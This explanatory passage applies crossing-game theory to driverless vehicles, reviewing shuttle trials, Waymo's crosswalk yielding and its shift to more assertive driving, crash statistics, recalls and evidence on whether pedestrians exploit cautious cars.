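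Minimising Φ is as sensitive to wrong payoffs as fictitious play. Suppose a crash costs both players 300 seconds, the car's delay is 4 seconds, and its planner assumes the pedestrian's delay is 3 seconds when it is really 6. The planner sends the car first. With the true figure, the same rule would send the pedestrian first, so both may go.

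## Driverless vehicles on public roads

The simulated drivers in the planner tests never learned what to expect from the vehicle, but people who meet the same driverless vehicles on their streets for months can. Millard-Ball's prediction that people will stop waiting for a vehicle that always yields depends on this learning. The evidence so far comes mainly from slow minibuses in European trials and from robotaxis (driverless taxis) in American cities. Most public information about robotaxis concerns Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet.

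### Minibuses in La Rochelle and Trikala

The CityMobil2 project ran driverless shuttles in La Rochelle, France, from November 2014 to April 2015, and in Trikala, Greece, from September 2015 to February 2016. They had no steering wheel and travelled at 7 to 14 kilometres per hour, roughly jogging pace. Madigan, Nordhoff and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding interactions between Automated Road Transport Systems and other road users*, coded about 23 hours of film from cameras on one of the shuttles. They counted an interaction when somebody entered the shuttle's path within about five metres of it, or stopped or changed course because of it. Their categories covered 516 interactions:

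| What the other road user did | Trikala | La Rochelle |
|---|---|---|
| Crossed ahead of the shuttle | 125 | 61 |
| Passed alongside it | 85 | 140 |
| Changed course | 36 | 27 |
| Stopped to let it pass | 22 | 15 |
| "Tested" it | 3 | 2 |

A "test" was an interaction in which somebody deliberately stepped into the shuttle's path or left it only at the last moment. Two middle-aged men in Trikala jumped out to see whether the shuttle would stop, and a teenage girl stuck out her leg. In La Rochelle, two teenage boys ran back and forth in front of it, and a middle-aged man seemed to be communicating with its operator. These tests amounted to one every 4.8 hours, or about one in 100 interactions.

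Camara and colleagues later gave a higher figure of one deliberate step into the road every three hours. They may have picked up the wrong rate, because Madigan and colleagues use the phrase "every three hours" for near misses. Even for near misses the rate looks too low, since 14 of them in that much film works out at one every 1.7 hours. Few of the near misses were provocations. Some people had their backs to the shuttle, others were slow to leave a corner, and several were using a pedestrian crossing where they probably expected it to stop.

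The shuttles also did not yield to everybody, so the minibus trials are a weak test of what happens when a vehicle always yields. At one busy crossing in Trikala, the shuttle did not seem to stop completely. Nine people at zebra crossings in Trikala stopped to let it go first, although they had priority. In a later trial in Oslo, automated shuttles failed to give way at pedestrian crossings in 26% to 50% of interactions.

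The 186 road users who crossed ahead of the shuttle, five times as many as stopped for it, might be a better sign of exploitation. At its typical speed of about three metres per second, a shuttle five metres away arrives in under two seconds, and few people would step out that close to a car. But they might do the same in front of any vehicle moving at jogging pace, and the researchers had no film of a minibus with a human driver to compare. All the film was also shot about four months after each service began, so it can't show whether people grew bolder within days, as Camara and colleagues say they did.

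### Robotaxis at crosswalks

In late 2024 Geoffrey Fowler, a Washington Post columnist, tested Waymo's cars at a marked crosswalk on his street in San Francisco by taking one step off the kerb and waiting to see whether they stopped. Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop For Pedestrians In Crosswalks?* reports that he tried this more than 20 times and the cars stopped about three times in ten. Ionescu (2024), in *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians*, reports that Fowler recorded more than a dozen failures to stop in one week.

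Fowler could not work out what determined whether the car stopped. Lighter traffic, a second pedestrian and an outstretched foot each worked only some of the time, but darting into the street did make it stop.

Waymo told Fowler that its cars look for signs that a pedestrian means to cross, including forward motion, and also consider the speed and closeness of other vehicles. A car might not stop if the cars beside it aren't yielding. This is plausibly safer, since a stopped car can hide a pedestrian from a driver in the next lane. Fowler replied that California law requires cars to stop for a pedestrian in a crosswalk, whatever the software predicts. Phil Koopman, who researches autonomous-vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, agreed and suggested that a Waymo stopping conspicuously might encourage other drivers to stop.

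A car that uses forward motion to judge a pedestrian's intent treats someone who steps out and then waits as yielding. It therefore drives past people who pause to see what it will do and stops for those who keep walking. In the game of Chicken, this is a best response to the pedestrian's apparent choice. Crosswalk markings should resolve the conflict in the pedestrian's favour, but in most of Fowler's attempts to cross they did not. He proposed a flashing beacon that pedestrians could switch on to make it clearer to both sides who goes first.

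His test was small, so if the cars stopped six times in 20, their true stopping rate at that crosswalk could be anywhere from about 12% to 54%. He also did not count how often human drivers stopped for him, though he accepts that many don't. Madigan and colleagues cite a 1998 Swedish study in which drivers gave way at a zebra crossing in 5% of cases where a pedestrian was present. Waymo's cars may have yielded at least as often as human drivers in San Francisco, but they clearly did not always yield.

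In August 2026, a two-year-old fell while crossing Sanchez Street in San Francisco with her father. He said that a Waymo nearly ran her over and stopped within 13 feet (four metres) of her, while Waymo said that the car would not have hit her (Maxwell, 2026, *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell In Noe Valley*). *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that also found close calls with pedestrians and cyclists. These press reports show that people find some of these encounters frightening, but not how common they are.

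### Making the cars "confidently assertive"

The best evidence that extreme politeness has drawbacks is Waymo's own change of approach. In December 2025 Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told the Wall Street Journal that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". He said that it needed to do this to expand the service in San Francisco, and that vehicles become disruptive when they are too passive (Bindley 2025, *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*).

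The older cars had been predictable in the way Millard-Ball feared. When two cars reach a four-way stop together, the more assertive driver usually goes first. Bindley told NPR, in WRVO's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025), that a Waymo would always let the other car go. Other drivers could therefore count on going first. By late 2025, a Waymo that arrived first was more likely to take its turn.

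Marc Schreiber, a pedestrian, told Bindley that a Waymo surprised him at a crosswalk by accelerating as soon as he had passed its front. Moving off at that moment saves the car time without hitting anyone, but it brings back some of the discomfort that Camara and Fox proposed as a substitute for collisions. Ludwick did not describe this behavior as a deterrent or suggest that Waymo intended to frighten anyone.

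His reasons also have more to do with traffic in general than with pedestrians who push in front. One example was a car stuck behind a stopped delivery truck because it would not cross a double yellow line. Waymo's cars now go round, as a human driver would. A car that follows a rule too literally would get stuck like this even if nobody was trying to exploit it.

Driving more like humans has also led autonomous vehicles to break traffic laws. Police in San Bruno, California, pulled over a Waymo for an illegal U-turn in September 2025 but could not issue a ticket because the car had no driver. Bindley reported that the law was about to change. Fines would give operators a reason to respect other people's right of way, regardless of how much risk each pedestrian is willing to take.

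### Standing in front of a car

Some people exploit a robotaxi's caution for reasons other than crossing the road sooner. 404 Media's *Men Harassed A Woman In A Driverless Waymo, Trapping Her In Traffic* reports that two men in San Francisco stood in front of a Waymo to stop it from moving and asked the woman inside for her phone number. Newser's *It's a Risk of Driverless Taxis That May Come as a Surprise* describes that case and another in which men in a car followed a passenger nearly to her home. Waymo says such incidents are rare.

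The crossing game fits the first case badly, because the two men wanted to delay the car and could do so for as long as they liked. Once the car has stopped, the small chance that it will fail to brake does little to discourage them. A human driver might reverse, sound the horn or edge forward. An occasional blockade is a much smaller problem for traffic than thousands of pedestrians each crossing to save three seconds, but it is far worse for the passenger.

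No operator seems to publish how often people block or test its cars. Mercedes and Volvo worried about such behaviour before robotaxis were common. Madigan and colleagues report that manufacturers feared other road users would bully obviously automated vehicles. Waymo's cars are easy to recognise, so other road users can treat them differently from human-driven cars if they want to.

### What the crash record measures

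Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026 and 82% fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The company counts crashes whoever was at fault. These are its figures for the types of injury crash closest to a contest over priority:

| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
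| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 |

An independent study of crashes from 2021 to 2024 by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, found a smaller advantage. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that, over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people would normally report to the police than human drivers did. The reduction was 35% in San Francisco, while the rate in Austin was 4% higher than for human drivers, though the Austin sample was small. The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, close to Waymo's figure. IIHS could not calculate rates for other robotaxi companies because they do not publish their mileage.

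Neither count records who went first. Waymo includes a crash only if something touched its vehicle, so its count would leave out Fowler's crosswalk attempts, the fallen toddler and the blocked passenger. It would also leave out pedestrians who gave up waiting and the time cars spent behind people who would not let them through. A fleet that drove past hesitant pedestrians could therefore have the same crash rate as one that stopped for all of them.

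The figures do bear on the size of the threat in the theory. If a Waymo has a real conflict with a pedestrian once every 100 miles, which is probably an underestimate for San Francisco, there were 2.7 million conflicts. If the cars and pedestrians had played Sequential Chicken from sixteen squares away, with a crash as bad as a 100-turn delay, about 12,000 of those conflicts would have ended in a collision. Even the single game's rate of one in 10,000 would have given about 270. Waymo counted seven crashes that injured a pedestrian. The collision risk for its cars in San Francisco is evidently far lower than in those versions of the game. Pedestrians may hold back out of habit or courtesy, or because they do not know how reliably the cars brake.

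Yielding also carries the risk of being hit from behind. The last row of the table shows that Waymo's advantage is smallest in rear-end crashes, where the car in front is often the Waymo. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 serious crashes between August 2025 and March 2026. In 48 of them another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind, six times while the Waymo was yielding to a pedestrian or another vehicle. In Denver in August 2026, a driver hit a Waymo that had slowed for a pedestrian, and police cited the driver for following too closely, according to Metzger (2026), in *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault*. The two-player crossing game leaves out the driver behind, so its three-second delay for yielding understates the loss when that driver fails to stop.

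### Recalls and investigations

The robotaxi incidents in regulators' files mostly involve cars that failed to wait when they should have. Waymo's cars in Austin and Atlanta illegally passed stopped school buses, and in December 2025 the company said it would voluntarily recall its software. The cars kept passing stopped buses after an update, according to Streetsblog NYC (2026).

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an investigation after a Waymo car struck a child outside an elementary school in Santa Monica in January 2026. The child had stepped out from behind an SUV, and the car braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before the impact. The child had minor injuries, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. Neither side had time to negotiate priority, but the collision shows why a planner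 needs to slow the car near places where a child could appear, even when it has detected nobody to model as a player.

*Waymo Encounters Police Blockade And Speeds Right By* (Woodard, 2026) reports that in November 2026 a Waymo in San Francisco tried to get around police cars that were holding back traffic. A police car blocking the road, like the flashing lights of a school bus, shows everyone who has to wait, so equilibrium selection should be easy. But the autonomous vehicle must first recognise the signal, and a payoff table cannot ensure that it does.

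According to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026), Waymo was operating in 15 American cities by August 2026, and its cars kept encountering situations they had no set response for. A larger fleet will encounter more of these situations and more people who have had time to learn how its cars behave.

### What companies disclose about their planners

Waymo's statements about crosswalks and assertiveness describe a car that predicts whether a pedestrian will cross and considers what nearby vehicles are doing. They do not mention equilibria, and they are too general to show whether the car uses an ordinary predict-then-act planner or one that also predicts how the pedestrian would respond to each of the car's possible moves.

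Companies have published somewhat more in technical settings. At a public presentation in 2022, Tesla engineers described a planner that considers several ways for its car and another road user to resolve a conflict, with the car asserting itself in some and yielding in others. It scores the resulting joint trajectories on criteria such as collision risk, comfort and resemblance to human driving, and chooses the best one without checking whether the other road user would want to follow their part of it. *Imitation Is Not Enough*, a 2022 paper by Lu and colleagues, a team that included Waymo researchers, combines imitation of human drivers with reinforcement learning. This method does not solve for an equilibrium either, and the paper does not show what software Waymo's taxis run.

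These examples do not rule out that some companies use equilibrium methods, since most planner software is secret. Roadside observers would also find it hard to tell. A car playing a mixed strategy would sometimes stop and sometimes drive on in identical conditions. Fowler saw that sort of inconsistency, but the traffic around him differed from one attempt to the next, so a planner that never randomised could have produced the same behaviour.

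### Whether people exploit cautious vehicles

Surveys support the first step of Millard-Ball's argument, that people will feel safer stepping out in front of automated vehicles, although respondents face no danger when they answer a questionnaire. *Wait or cross?* (2026), a paper on pedestrians and automated truck platoons, summarises a 2022 Australian questionnaire by Zhao and colleagues. Its 493 participants had a significantly stronger intention to cross in risky situations in front of automated vehicles than in front of human drivers, and saw less risk in doing so. In a Chinese study of 589 people by Feng and colleagues (2024), those who trusted automated vehicles more were also more willing to cross in front of them.

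Field experiments before the robotaxi services suggest more continuity with how pedestrians treat cars that have drivers. In 2016 Rothenbücher and colleagues hid a driver inside a costume that looked like an empty car seat. Madigan and colleagues report that most pedestrians who met the car dealt with it smoothly as long as it behaved predictably, and they found much the same around the shuttles. These were brief encounters with unfamiliar vehicles, so pedestrians had little time to learn to exploit them.

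The prediction has been only partly tested. The strongest support comes from the four-way stops, where other drivers could rely on a Waymo to wait, and Waymo later decided that its cars were too passive. This evidence consists of one reporter's description and one manager's explanation, with no counts of how often drivers took advantage. The blockades show that a few people will abuse a car that won't push past them, but nobody has recorded large numbers of ordinary pedestrians learning to walk out in front of robotaxis.

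The gridlock that Millard-Ball imagined in Planetizen would also require nearly all of a city's cars to be automated and to stop for anyone at a crossing. San Francisco in 2026 meets neither condition. Most of its cars still have human drivers, so a pedestrian who stepped out without looking would risk being hit, and Waymo's cars were already driving past some pedestrians in 2024. If companies respond to each sign that pedestrians are exploiting their cars by making the cars yield less often, the gridlock will never appear, even if his argument is sound.

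Operators could settle much of this with data they probably already have. A robotaxi's sensors track nearby pedestrians and human-driven cars. For each month since it arrived in a city, Waymo could compare how often pedestrians without priority step out in front of its cars and in front of human-driven cars at the same speed and distance. If people learn to exploit cautious vehicles, the gap should widen over time, and it should have narrowed after Waymo's cars became more assertive in 2025.
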